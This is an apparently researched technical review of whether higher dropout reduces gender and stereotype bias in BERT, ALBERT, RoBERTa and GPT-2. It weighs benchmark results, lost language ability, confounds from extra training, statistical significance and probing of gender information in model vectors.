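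| Model | CoLA, released | CoLA, dropout | CoLA, CDA | GLUE average, released | GLUE average, dropout | GLUE average, CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 55.89 | 49.83 | 55.90 | 77.74 | 76.28 | 77.52 |
| ALBERT | 55.51 | 12.37 | 53.11 | 79.10 | 73.44 | 78.08 |
| RoBERTa | 57.61 | 51.60 | 59.39 | 81.28 | 79.17 | 80.97 |
| GPT-2 | 29.10 | 30.48 | 37.57 | 73.01 | 73.16 | 74.21 |

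ALBERT's CoLA score fell from 55.51 to 12.37. The lower score is an average that may include failed runs, since two runs at 0 and one at 37 would give about the same result. ALBERT also fell from 71.36 to 56.56 on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and guessing is right about half the time. Its scores on sentiment and several other tasks hardly changed.

The comparison with CDA helps to identify the cause, because both treatments used the same amount of extra training on Wikipedia. ALBERT's language modelling score fell under both, but its score on CoLA, a test of grammar judgement, collapsed only under dropout. In all four models, the dropout version scored at least six points lower on CoLA than the CDA version. GPT-2's small gain with dropout is therefore weak evidence that dropout did no harm, since the same amount of training with CDA raised its score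 by more than eight points.

Measures of ability can conflict, just as bias measures do. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the words of unseen text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely words. Dropout training raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 37.4, although its language modelling score barely changed. BERT's perplexity improved slightly, from 4.47 to 4.20, but its CoLA score fell by six points. Meade and colleagues suggest that BERT benefited from the additional Wikipedia text.

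### Gender knowledge that a model needs

A debiased model should stop assuming that a nurse is a woman but still use "her" when the context shows that someone is a woman. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests these two abilities separately. It has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word masked. In 984 gender-specific sentences, the context determines the gender, as in "The lady made ___ Spurs debut in the North London derby". The other 1,522 are gender-neutral and contain no such clue.

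For each sentence, the tester finds the model's most probable masculine word and its most probable feminine word and takes the absolute difference between their probabilities. Averaging these differences over each set of sentences gives three scores:

$$\text{GSS} = D_{\text{specific}}, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - D_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2 \times \text{GSS} \times \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

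The gender-specific score (GSS) is high if the model strongly favours one gender where the context indicates one. The gender-neutral score (GNS) is high if the model favours neither gender where the context gives no clue. The gender invariance score (GIS) combines the two. A model with no gender preferences would have a perfect GNS but a GSS and a GIS of zero, whereas a random model gets 50 on StereoSet's combined score. The formula ignores which gender the model favours, so a model that confidently chose "his" for a lady would get full credit.

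Weak models look fair on the neutral sentences. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, has a GNS of 93.3, compared with 63.7 for BERT Base, although nobody tried to debias it. But its GSS is only 29.7, compared with BERT Base's 58.0.

The table shows the results for dropout, with scores multiplied by 100. The treated BERT Large and ALBERT Large are the versions Google released in 2020. Zakizadeh and colleagues treated the two base models, mainly following Meade and colleagues' procedure.

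| Model | GSS | GNS | GIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Large | 64.83 → 19.70 | 58.70 → 91.09 | 61.61 → 32.40 |
| BERT Base | 58.02 → 55.17 | 63.91 → 68.59 | 60.82 → 61.15 |
| RoBERTa Base | 57.99 → 57.27 | 73.38 → 78.90 | 64.78 → 66.37 |
| ALBERT Large | 43.19 → 50.98 | 90.71 → 71.43 | 58.51 → 59.50 |

Dropout reduced BERT Large's average difference between the two genders by 78 per cent on neutral sentences, but also by 70 per cent on gender-specific sentences, where the context settles the gender. It therefore weakened necessary preferences almost as much as unwanted ones. CDA was more selective, with reductions of 62 per cent on neutral sentences and 32 per cent on gender-specific ones.

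Zakizadeh and colleagues then tested whether the treated BERT Large would still fill the gap with a gendered word where one belonged. Its top prediction was a gendered word, of either gender, in 75.2 per cent of the gender-specific sentences, down from 82.4 per cent before treatment. They conclude that the model can still select suitable words but gives them too little probability.

Low confidence could also explain some of the apparent gain in fairness. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20, and after treatment gives them 0.15 and 0.05. The difference falls from 0.40 to 0.10, which raises the GNS, but "he" is still three times as likely as "she".

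Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that BERT Large's loss may have occurred because the model relied on a particular subset of pathways to represent gender, and dropout "prunes" those pathways. They also mention randomness in training as a possible cause, but they did not look inside the model to test either idea. The pathways explanation partly fits the linear analysis of dropout, in which a signal carried by few units is the easiest to weaken, but that analysis predicts a loss far smaller than 70 per cent.

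By contrast, ALBERT Large became more decisive on gender-specific sentences and more one-sided on neutral ones. This is consistent with the rise in its DisCo score in the 2020 experiment and is further evidence that dropout did not remove gender associations from ALBERT.

The results for the base models are more favourable to dropout. In RoBERTa, the difference between genders fell by 21 per cent on neutral sentences and by only 1 per cent on gender-specific ones. In BERT Base, the reductions were 13 and 5 per cent. These gains are small and were not checked with repeated runs, but they are larger on neutral sentences, as they should be. The contrast between BERT Base and BERT Large also helps to explain why the 2020 results were stronger than later ones. Both models were evaluated on the same test here, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, and model size or length of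 training probably matters too.

Zakizadeh and colleagues also changed the dates in some sentences and found that earlier dates made most models favour one gender more strongly. CDA largely corrected this, while dropout did not. This counts against the idea that dropout can reduce associations nobody has listed. Dates are not on any list of gendered words, but swapping "he" and "she" balances how often each appears near a given date.

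### Losses that broad averages dilute

Few GLUE items involve gender or occupations, so a GLUE average can understate how much debiasing lowers performance. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* counts 174 items with female words and 96 with occupation words among CoLA's 1,043. The researchers fine-tuned BERT Base on all nine GLUE tasks with dropout, CDA or a third method, then scored the items with gendered or occupational words separately.

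With dropout, the CoLA score rose by 0.42 points overall but fell by 0.14 on items with female words. Averaged over the nine tasks, the score fell by 0.33 points on the full set and by 0.59 on both items with female words and items with occupation words. In every task, both kinds of item did worse than the full set.

The consistency of the differences is more convincing than their size. One task has only 27 items with female words, so each is worth 3.7 points, while the difference in question is 0.2 points. CDA lowered scores by an average of 1.03 points overall and 1.64 points on items with female words, more than dropout did. However, the researchers raised dropout during fine-tuning, so their figures do not show how much continued pretraining with more dropout would lower scores.

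### Better models tend to score as more biased

Nadeem and colleagues noticed in 2020 that stronger language models had higher stereotype scores. From GPT-2 small to medium to large, the language modelling score rose from 83.6 to 85.9 to 88.3, and the stereotype score from 56.4 to 58.2 to 60.1. They thought this might be unavoidable as long as models learn from text that contains stereotypes.

In 2026, Trhlik and colleagues measured the relationship between bias and performance across more models, using the same averaged scores as in their debiasing tests. The correlation was 0.753 for 16 standard models and 0.833 for nine BabyLMs. Both figures are uncertain. With nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.96, and many of the standard models are closely related, trained on different text such as legal documents or tweets.

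The correlation could arise because weak models guess, because strong models learn stereotypes more thoroughly, or both. Either way, a treated model that has lost ability should have a lower bias score than the original, even if the treatment had no specific effect on bias. It is fairer to compare the treated model with an untreated model of similar ability. The 2020 comparison of the treated BERT Large with BERT Small did this, and its result suggests that lost ability does not fully explain the lower bias score.

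A model can lose ability and score as less biased without simply guessing. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) translated 362 English test items into seven languages and tested ten models. The average stereotype score fell in all 70 combinations of model and language, and the models also became worse at rejecting unrelated answers. But their scores on individual items stayed as far from neutral as in English. In Hindi, the scores also changed little when items were reworded (a correlation of 0.84 between versions), whereas guessing would have made them inconsistent. The models still had definite preferences, but in a different pattern from the English ones.

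Dropout could move the average score closer to 50 without weakening the model's preferences if it made some of them more stereotyped and others less so. Comparing each item's score before and after treatment would show whether this had happened.

### Whether the loss is acceptable

The main reply to the claim that dropout weakens models is that ALBERT is an exception. In the experiment by Meade and colleagues, BERT lost about one point of its language modelling score and 1.5 points of its GLUE average. RoBERTa lost 0.1 and 2.1 points, and GPT-2 lost 0.6 and 0. Almost all of BERT's GLUE loss came from CoLA and from WNLI, which has only 71 test items. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps models relearn what a task requires, so the GLUE scores may hide some damage to the pretrained model, but this may not matter to a developer who plans to fine-tune it.

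However, bias also fell only slightly or inconsistently in these three models. Dropout reduced bias most in ALBERT and BERT Large, which also had the clearest losses in ability. No study so far has found a case where dropout greatly reduced bias and kept losses small on every measure of ability.

Lyu and colleagues write that CDA and dropout consistently lower the language modelling score by one to seven points, but their table shows losses from dropout of 0.6 points for GPT-2, 1.1 for BERT and 12.7 for ALBERT. These figures come from Meade and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

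The paper's new result is for Llama 2, a left-to-right model with seven billion parameters, about 20 times as many as BERT Large. With dropout, its gender stereotype score went from 56.25 to 56.02 and its race score from 43.36 to 44.15, both slightly closer to 50. The paper gives a language modelling score of 91.84 with dropout but none without it, so the effect on language modelling is unknown. It also reports an ICAT of 87.58, but its other scores give about 80. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that dropout has little benefit in a larger model.

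How much loss is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A developer sorting product reviews by sentiment might accept a model that is worse at judging grammar, since accuracy on sentiment barely changed even in ALBERT. The loss of gender knowledge in BERT Large is harder to accept in a system that writes or translates text about people, which must keep a person's pronouns consistent.

Other methods can greatly reduce bias with less harm to a model's performance. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) describes training BERT-style models to predict men and women equally often for each profession. The deviation from an even split fell by more than 98 per cent, while the models' loss on other text rose by 2.3 to 14.5 per cent and GLUE scores stayed steady. The training targeted the same quantity that the researchers measured, so the 98 per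 cent reduction may not carry over to other bias tests.

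## Extra training, tuning and chance as rival explanations

A bias score can improve after dropout training, with no loss of language ability, for reasons unrelated to dropout. Training on extra text may have changed the score, or the researchers may have tried several settings and reported the one that happened to score best. The change may also be too small to distinguish from chance, because the tests contain few items and separately trained copies of BERT differ a great deal in their scores.

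### What extra training does on its own

Webster et al. and Meade et al. compared their dropout models with the released versions. The dropout models had also been trained for thousands more steps on Wikipedia, so the comparison mixes the effect of dropout with the effect of extra training. Separating the two requires a third model, trained on the same text for the same number of steps at the original dropout rate.

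Webster and colleagues must have trained a control model for BERT, because their nine combinations included the default rate of 0.10 for both kinds of dropout, but they did not publish its scores. For ALBERT, whose default is zero, the lowest rate they tried was 0.01, which would have been close to a proper control. Their name-swapping experiment helps to fill this gap, but only for DisCo scores.

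Meade and colleagues do not list a default-dropout run either. Their CDA models are a partial substitute, because they had the same amount of extra training on Wikipedia. If dropout and CDA change a score by the same amount, the most likely cause is their shared training. In GPT-2, the two methods did change scores by the same amount on most measures. The StereoSet figures for the treated models are means of three runs.

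| GPT-2 score | Released | Dropout | CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAT, gender | 0.113 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| SEAT, race | 0.448 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| SEAT, religion | 0.376 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| StereoSet, gender | 62.65 | 63.06 | 64.02 |
| StereoSet, race | 58.90 | 57.49 | 57.51 |
| StereoSet, religion | 63.26 | 64.28 | 64.12 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.87 | 57.63 | 56.87 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.69 | 60.47 | 60.66 |
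| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.86 | 52.38 | 51.43 |

In seven of the nine rows, the dropout and CDA models are closer to each other than either is to the released model. They are even closer on the six separate tests behind the SEAT average for gender, where they never differed by more than 0.032, even though some effects rose by about 0.9. These associations grew about as much with CDA, which should have weakened them, as with dropout.

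The CDA results suggest that much of GPT-2's improvement on race and religion came from the Wikipedia text, which weakens the improvement as evidence that dropout can reduce biases nobody has targeted. CDA is not a perfect control, since the swapped words may have their own effects, and two different treatments could produce similar scores by coincidence. But that coincidence would have had to occur with three separately trained CDA models, one for each kind of bias.

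Results for the other models are less uniform. Across all four models and three kinds of bias, the SEAT average moved in the same direction under dropout and CDA in 10 of 12 cases, though often by different amounts. In one of the two exceptions, RoBERTa's gender average fell from 0.940 to 0.880 with CDA but rose to 1.074 with dropout, so extra training alone cannot explain that rise.

Extra training also affects measures of ability. BERT's perplexity improved to 4.20 with dropout and to 4.10 with CDA, which is consistent with the extra Wikipedia text being the cause. Compared with the released model, GPT-2's perplexity worsened by 7.2 with dropout, but also by 5.2 with CDA, so about 70 per cent of the damage that might be blamed on dropout also occurred without it.

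Trhlik and colleagues separated the effect of CDA's swapped words from the effect of the extra text it adds. They trained one BabyLM from scratch with two-sided CDA, which made the corpus about 59 per cent larger, and another on a corpus enlarged by duplicating the same number of sentences, chosen at random. They compared the models at equal numbers of training steps. Random duplication lowered performance as much as CDA did but reduced bias only slightly. The loss of performance therefore came from repeating text, while most of the reduction in bias came from the swapped words. Trhlik and colleagues describe no similar control for their dropout models.

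### Choosing the setting with the best score

Webster and colleagues chose BERT's dropout setting by its low correlations and then reported those same correlations. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because a setting can have the lowest correlations partly by luck. If all nine settings worked equally well and their scores differed only through random variation with a standard deviation of σ, the lowest of the nine scores would be, on average, about 1.49σ below the true value. The released model has only one set of scores, so selection does not lower them in this way.

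The published figures allow a rough estimate of this selection bias. The treated BERT's coreference correlation had a standard deviation of 0.08 over five task-training runs, so their average has a standard error of about 0.08/√5, or 0.036. Picking the lowest of nine such averages would exaggerate the fall by about 0.05, compared with a reported fall of 0.27. For STS-B, the same calculation gives about 0.05, but the reported fall was only 0.13, so luck in the selection could account for a third of it.

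These estimates leave out the randomness of the continued pretraining, because Webster and colleagues repeated only the task training. Selection alone could produce the whole fall in the coreference score if σ were about 0.18. The 25 copies of BERT Base in *The MultiBERTs* had correlations from 0.1 to 0.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. The nine dropout runs began from the same released model, so they should have varied less. Selection therefore probably exaggerated the fall in the coreference score but did not produce all of it.

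A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the setting on one measure and reporting another, or by retraining the chosen model with new random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). Meade and colleagues came close to the first approach by taking their BERT settings from the 2020 paper and testing them on measures that had not been used to choose those settings. Their BERT results therefore do not have this upward bias. They found much smaller improvements, which is consistent with some inflation in the 2020 results, although the two experiments also differed in model size and training length.

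Reporting many scores creates a similar risk. Four models, three kinds of bias and three benchmarks give 36 comparisons. Even if dropout had no effect, about two of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, showing either less bias or more.

### Five sentence pairs out of 262

CrowS-Pairs percentages are easier to judge as numbers of sentence pairs. BERT's 1.91-point improvement on gender means that it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 145 of 262 pairs instead of 150, a net change of only five. Its larger improvement on religion, 7.62 points, was a net change of eight, from 66 of 105 pairs to 58.

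If we treat the pairs as a sample from all the sentences that people could have written on a subject, the standard error of a percentage is

$$SE = 100\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

where q is the share of stereotyped choices and n the number of pairs. This gives 3.1 points for gender and 4.7 for religion. The 95 per cent interval for the released BERT's gender score therefore runs from about 51 to 63, which easily includes the score after treatment.

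Comparing two such intervals is too cautious, however, because both models judged the same pairs. A pair on which neither changed its choice tells us nothing about the treatment. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that switched. Let b be the number that switched from the stereotyped sentence to the other one, and c the number that switched the opposite way. If the treatment had no consistent effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and

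$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would be beyond ±1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time. With small numbers, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for tosses of a fair coin.

The published percentages give b − c but not b + c, the total number of pairs that switched. For gender, b − c is 5, so BERT's improvement cannot be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, whatever b + c is. The evidence would be strongest if exactly five pairs switched, all away from the stereotype. The probability of five coin tosses all landing the same way is 2/32, or 0.063, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Any additional switches would make the evidence weaker. If 15 pairs moved away from the stereotype and 10 towards it, for example, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.42.

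For religion, the result depends on the missing number:

| Away from the stereotype | Towards the stereotype | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |

The change is significant only if no more than two pairs moved towards the stereotype. Anyone who still has the two models' choices on each pair could check this in minutes. But even a significant result would apply only to these two models, because the test does not show whether repeating the dropout training would have the same effect.

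### Variation between training runs

Repeating the training can change the conclusion. In the main run by Meade and colleagues, BERT's StereoSet score for religion improved from 59.70 to 59.13 with dropout. Over three runs, the score with dropout averaged 59.72 (standard deviation 0.59), which is no improvement.

Differences between models pretrained from scratch are larger. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained five BERT Base and five BERT Large models, changing only the random seed. The Base models averaged 58.2 on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and 68.9 on the religion pairs, with a standard deviation of 8.0. Both standard deviations exceed the corresponding improvements that Meade and colleagues found with dropout, although the two teams scored the pairs differently.

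StereoSet was steadier, with standard deviations of 0.7 for gender and 2.8 for religion in BERT Base. SEAT was the least reliable. On some of its tests, models that differed only in their random seed showed opposite associations. The result could also depend on whether the researchers used the vector for the whole sentence or those for the target words. Yet the models performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, with sentiment accuracy of 91.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to limit any conclusion to the model they tested.

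The measures from the 2020 experiment vary in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained five copies of BERT Large and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce models that are equally accurate on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. On STS-B, accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation with the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 0.960 to 0.965 and the correlation from 0.26 to 0.51.

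The dropout model's STS-B correlation of 0.43 is well within the range for untreated models. Its coreference correlation of 0.10 is below the range that D'Amour and colleagues found, which makes it the stronger of the two results. But the comparison is loose, because D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for the coreference task, whereas Webster and colleagues kept it fixed. With BERT fixed, some of the untreated Base models in *The MultiBERTs* also had correlations of about 0.1.

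This objection about seed variation is weaker against Webster and colleagues because they compared a treated model with its own earlier state, which removes much of the variation between seeds. *The MultiBERTs* shows the benefit of this comparison in 25 models. Their correlations after CDA ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlapped with the range before CDA, but the correlation fell in most of the models, and the average fall was highly significant (p = 0.001).

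The team calculated this with a method it calls the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the test in the same way.
3. Calculate the average difference between the treated and untreated versions of the drawn models on the drawn occupations.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the difference has the wrong sign. That share is the p-value.

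When CDA from scratch was compared with CDA in continued pretraining, resampling both seeds and occupations gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only seeds gave 0.005, and resampling only occupations gave 0.053. A researcher who resampled only seeds, ignoring the small number of occupations, would have reported a clear difference between the two methods.

The 2020 dropout experiment has only one pair of models for BERT and one for ALBERT, and a paired comparison of this kind needs many. The treated BERT had lower correlations than the model it started from, but one pair is not enough to establish how often the same treatment would work on other BERTs. ALBERT's higher DisCo score is a reason to doubt that the effect is uniform.

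### Faults in the test items

More runs would not help if the test items are poor. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the WinoGender sentences behind the coreference score. It found that the benchmarks often fail to define clearly what they measure and rely on unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype.

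*BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version of StereoSet, gives an idea of how often particular faults occur. Its developers corrected five kinds that Blodgett and colleagues had described:

- 58 sentences paired groups or attributes that are not comparable.
- 47 used a harmless or irrelevant stereotype.
- 35 were awkwardly written.
- 15 offered options that did not really represent a stereotype and its opposite.
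- 9 applied a stereotype about a broad group to a narrower one.

Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, asked crowdworkers to check samples from it and from StereoSet, the other main benchmark. The workers accepted 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62 per cent of the StereoSet items. Nangia and colleagues were not neutral, but even their own figure implies that one CrowS-Pairs item in five is doubtful.

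The distinction in CrowS-Pairs between pairs that express a stereotype and pairs that contradict one is also ambiguous. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) point out in *Blind Men and the Elephant* that the two kinds often convey the same idea with the roles of the sentences reversed.

Faulty items can hide part of a real improvement. If only 62 per cent of items measure a stereotype and the rest do not respond to treatment, a true fall of 10 points appears as 6.2. Faulty items can also produce a false improvement. A model that has just been trained on more Wikipedia text may change its choice on an awkward sentence because the training changed which wordings it rates as likely. Using the same items before and after treatment therefore doesn't guarantee that the change in score reflects stereotypes.

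### An experiment that would isolate dropout

Researchers could separate these explanations with models that already exist. Google has released the 25 copies of BERT Base from *The MultiBERTs*, so nobody would need to pretrain new ones. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Set aside five of the 25 models for tuning. Continue pretraining each of them at all nine combinations of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and choose the best elevated setting using DisCo alone.
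2. Fix that setting, the final measures and the largest acceptable loss of ability before looking at any further results.
3. Make two copies of each of the other 20 models. Train both on the same Wikipedia passages, in the same order, with the same words hidden and the same learning rate. Keep one copy at 0.10 and use the elevated setting for the other.
4. Score the original and both copies on measures that played no part in tuning, such as the coreference correlation and a version of StereoSet without the faulty items.
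5. Test ability on unseen text, on grammar and on sentences where the context makes a person's gender clear.

The difference between the two copies is the effect of dropout, and the difference between the original and the copy with a dropout rate of 0.10 is the effect of extra training. Comparing the models saved after 2,000 steps with those saved at the end would show whether Meade and colleagues stopped training too early. The Multi-Bootstrap could combine the uncertainty from random seeds and test items.

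Twenty models should be enough to detect a moderate effect. If the effect on the coreference correlation had a standard deviation of 0.15 across models, the average over 20 would have a standard error of 0.034. The experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of 0.09, before allowing for the limited number of occupations. With five models, the fall would have to be at least 0.19 for the same chance of detection.

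The 45 tuning runs and 40 final runs would together take a modest amount of computation, about as much as pretraining two of these models. Each run would add 50,000 steps, as in the CDA experiment on the same models, which is 2.5 per cent of the two million steps in the original pretraining.

If both copies improved equally, the extra training on Wikipedia text would explain the improvement. If only the copy with elevated dropout improved and its ability did not fall, dropout would be the cause of the lower bias scores. If its ability also fell, researchers would need to compare it with untreated models of similar ability. *The MultiBERTs* provides these as well, because it includes versions of five models saved at 28 earlier points in their training.

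## How much gender information remains inside the model

StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the coreference test all score a model's predictions, so even a well-controlled experiment using them could miss a stereotype that remains inside the model. A treated BERT might give "he" and "she" equal probability after "the nurse said that" while its internal vector for "nurse" still resembled its vectors for words about women. That would matter to anyone who uses the vectors directly, such as to match CVs with job adverts, or trains a new classifier on them.

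*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether dropout removes gender information from a model's internal vectors. One dropout version of BERT Large contained less gender information than the original model, but more than a version trained with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). In BERT Base, gender was slightly easier to read from the vectors after dropout training than before.

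### Measuring information with a probe

To probe a model, researchers freeze its parameters, run texts through it and collect the vectors from one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict a property of each text, such as the gender of the person it describes, from its vector alone. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain information about that property.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much information a model contains. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained one probe to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo, and another to read tags drawn at random for each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the first probe was right 93.7 per cent of the time and the second 96.3 per cent. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so the second probe must have memorised them.

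Voita and Titov therefore measure how quickly a probe learns as well as how good it becomes. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the model's vectors for a set of biographies, though only the sender knows each person's gender. The sender transmits the genders like this:

1. The sender transmits a small first block at one bit per label, the cost of a coin toss.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
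3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, which is 0.15 bits at 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

The total is the online code length:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

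Here K is the number of classes, S the number of blocks, t with subscript i the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and p with subscript i the probe trained on those labels. Without a probe, n labels would cost n log₂ K bits, the uniform code length. Compression is the ratio of the two:

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

With two genders, sending 1,000 labels with a uniform code takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the first 10 labels take 10 bits and the other 990 take only 90, because the probe soon predicts them well. The online code length is then 100 bits, and the compression is 1,000/100 = 10. A probe that learned nothing would give a compression of about 1. Code length also distinguishes real tags from random ones. With ELMo, the random tags take 302,000 bits to send and the real tags take 173,000.

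Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used this method, but they printed the compression ratio inverted, as the online code length divided by the uniform code length. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the online one. Voita and Titov, for example, report a compression of 4.0 for 207,830 yes-or-no labels with an online code length of about 51,000 bits, where the inverted ratio would be about 0.25. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report compressions above 20 and treat higher values as a sign of more gender information, so the error is in the printed formula and not in their results.

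### Which dropout models they tested

The study covers two dropout versions of BERT Large and one each of BERT Base and RoBERTa Base. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not give checkpoint names, dropout rates or training lengths, but most of the models can be identified from their scores. The BERT Large that they call "pretrained dropout" is almost certainly the dropout model Google released in 2020, because its gender-neutral score (GNS) of 91.09 is exactly what Zakizadeh and colleagues reported for Google's model in 2023.

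The two base models' scores also match scores from 2023. These are probably the models that Zakizadeh and colleagues treated, mainly following the 2,000-step procedure of Meade and colleagues. The other BERT Large, labelled "post-hoc dropout" in the study, probably had similarly short training.

The table shows how the models did on the benchmarks. The target is 50 for CrowS-Pairs and 100 for ICAT and the GNS.

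| Model | CrowS-Pairs | ICAT | GNS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Large, released | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| BERT Large, 2020 dropout | 46.56 | 54.95 | 91.09 |
| BERT Large, later dropout | 57.63 | 67.45 | 64.03 |
| BERT Large, 2020 CDA | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| BERT Large, later CDA | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |
| BERT Base, released | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
| BERT Base, dropout | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |
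| RoBERTa Base, released | 54.96 | 66.50 | 73.38 |
| RoBERTa Base, dropout | 53.44 | 69.26 | 78.90 |

The 2020 dropout model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher score in 122 of the 262 CrowS-Pairs items on gender, compared with 145 for the released BERT Large. This net difference of 23 pairs is statistically significant unless the two models disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The later dropout training instead increased the number of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scored higher by six. It raised the GNS by 5 points, compared with 32 for the 2020 model.

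Webster and colleagues found a much larger effect than Meade and colleagues. Both dropout models are BERT Large, so model size cannot explain the difference. The most likely reason is length of training, although the dropout rates or the training text may also have differed.

The 2020 model's ICAT of 54.95 is worryingly close to the 50 that a random model gets. The study does not report ICAT's two components, the language modelling score and the stereotype score. If the language modelling score were still 85, the stereotype score would have to be about 68 or 32, much further from 50 than is usual for BERT. If the stereotype score were 50, the language modelling score would be only 55. Lost language ability is the more plausible explanation, because the model became much more neutral on the other two tests. Its CrowS-Pairs score is also close enough to 50 to be consistent with guessing.

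### Gender information by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then trained probes to read each person's gender from the vectors for 396,347 biographies in Bias in Bios. In the untreated models, compression fell through the earlier layers, then rose steeply to a peak in the final layer. BERT Large, unlike BERT Base, also had high compression in its first layer. RoBERTa Base had lower compression than either BERT model.

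The table lists the study's final-layer figures. The last column converts each compression, C, into the probability the probe typically gave to the correct gender (2 to the power −1/C).

| Model | Final-layer compression | Typical probability of the correct gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Large, released | 23.08 | 97.0% |
| BERT Large, 2020 CDA | 11.98 | 94.4% |
| BERT Large, later CDA | 20.34 | 96.6% |
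| BERT Base, released | 23.47 | 97.1% |
| BERT Base, dropout | 24.63 | 97.2% |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar give no final-layer compression figure for the 2020 dropout model. They write that its compression was lower than the released model's but that CDA had a stronger effect, so the figure must lie between 11.98 (CDA) and 23.08 (the released model). They describe the results of the later dropout training as inconsistent, with gender information sometimes preserved and sometimes amplified.

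In BERT Base the amplification was tiny, with the probe's typical probability rising by about a tenth of a percentage point. The study trained only one copy of the model with dropout, so a repeat might show a small fall instead. It is safer to conclude that dropout failed to reduce gender information than that it added any. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write in their summary that every method reduced gender encoding to some extent, which does not fit this result.

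In BERT Large, the 2020 dropout model was more neutral in its predictions than the 2020 CDA model, with a GNS of 91.09 against 84.26, yet a probe could extract gender from its vectors more easily. The two CDA models had almost the same GNS, but their compressions were 11.98 and 20.34. A model's neutrality on neutral sentences is therefore a poor guide to how much gender information its vectors contain.

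Dropout can't be fairly compared with CDA's fall in compression from 23.08 to 11.98, because Google trained that CDA model from scratch but applied dropout to an already pretrained BERT. The later CDA model also started from a pretrained BERT, and its compression fell by only 12 per cent. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that debiasing works better during pretraining than afterwards. Their CDA results support this, but the 2020 dropout model can't be used as evidence for it because Google applied dropout only after pretraining.

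They call a method effective only if, at every layer, compression is no higher than in the original model and at most slightly higher than in a network with random parameters. No method removed the gender information from every layer. Even in the best case, the 2020 CDA model, the probe typically gave the correct gender a probability of 94 per cent.

### Knowing someone's gender is not stereotyping

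High compression is not necessarily a fault, since most biographies contain "he" or "she" and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not mention deleting them before probing. BERT's final layer also has to predict masked pronouns, so it is unsurprising that gender information peaks there.

Results from the random networks in the same study support this innocent explanation. At one layer near the end of the network, the probe recovered gender more easily from random parameters than from trained ones. An untrained network has no stereotypes, so the probe must have relied on words in the biographies there. The trained models may also contain stereotypes, but this test cannot distinguish them from gender information in the biographies' wording.

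For the same reason, the lower compression in the 2020 dropout model may not be an improvement. That model had also lost most of its preference for the correct gender in sentences where the context determines it, so part of the fall in compression could come from the same loss of useful knowledge.

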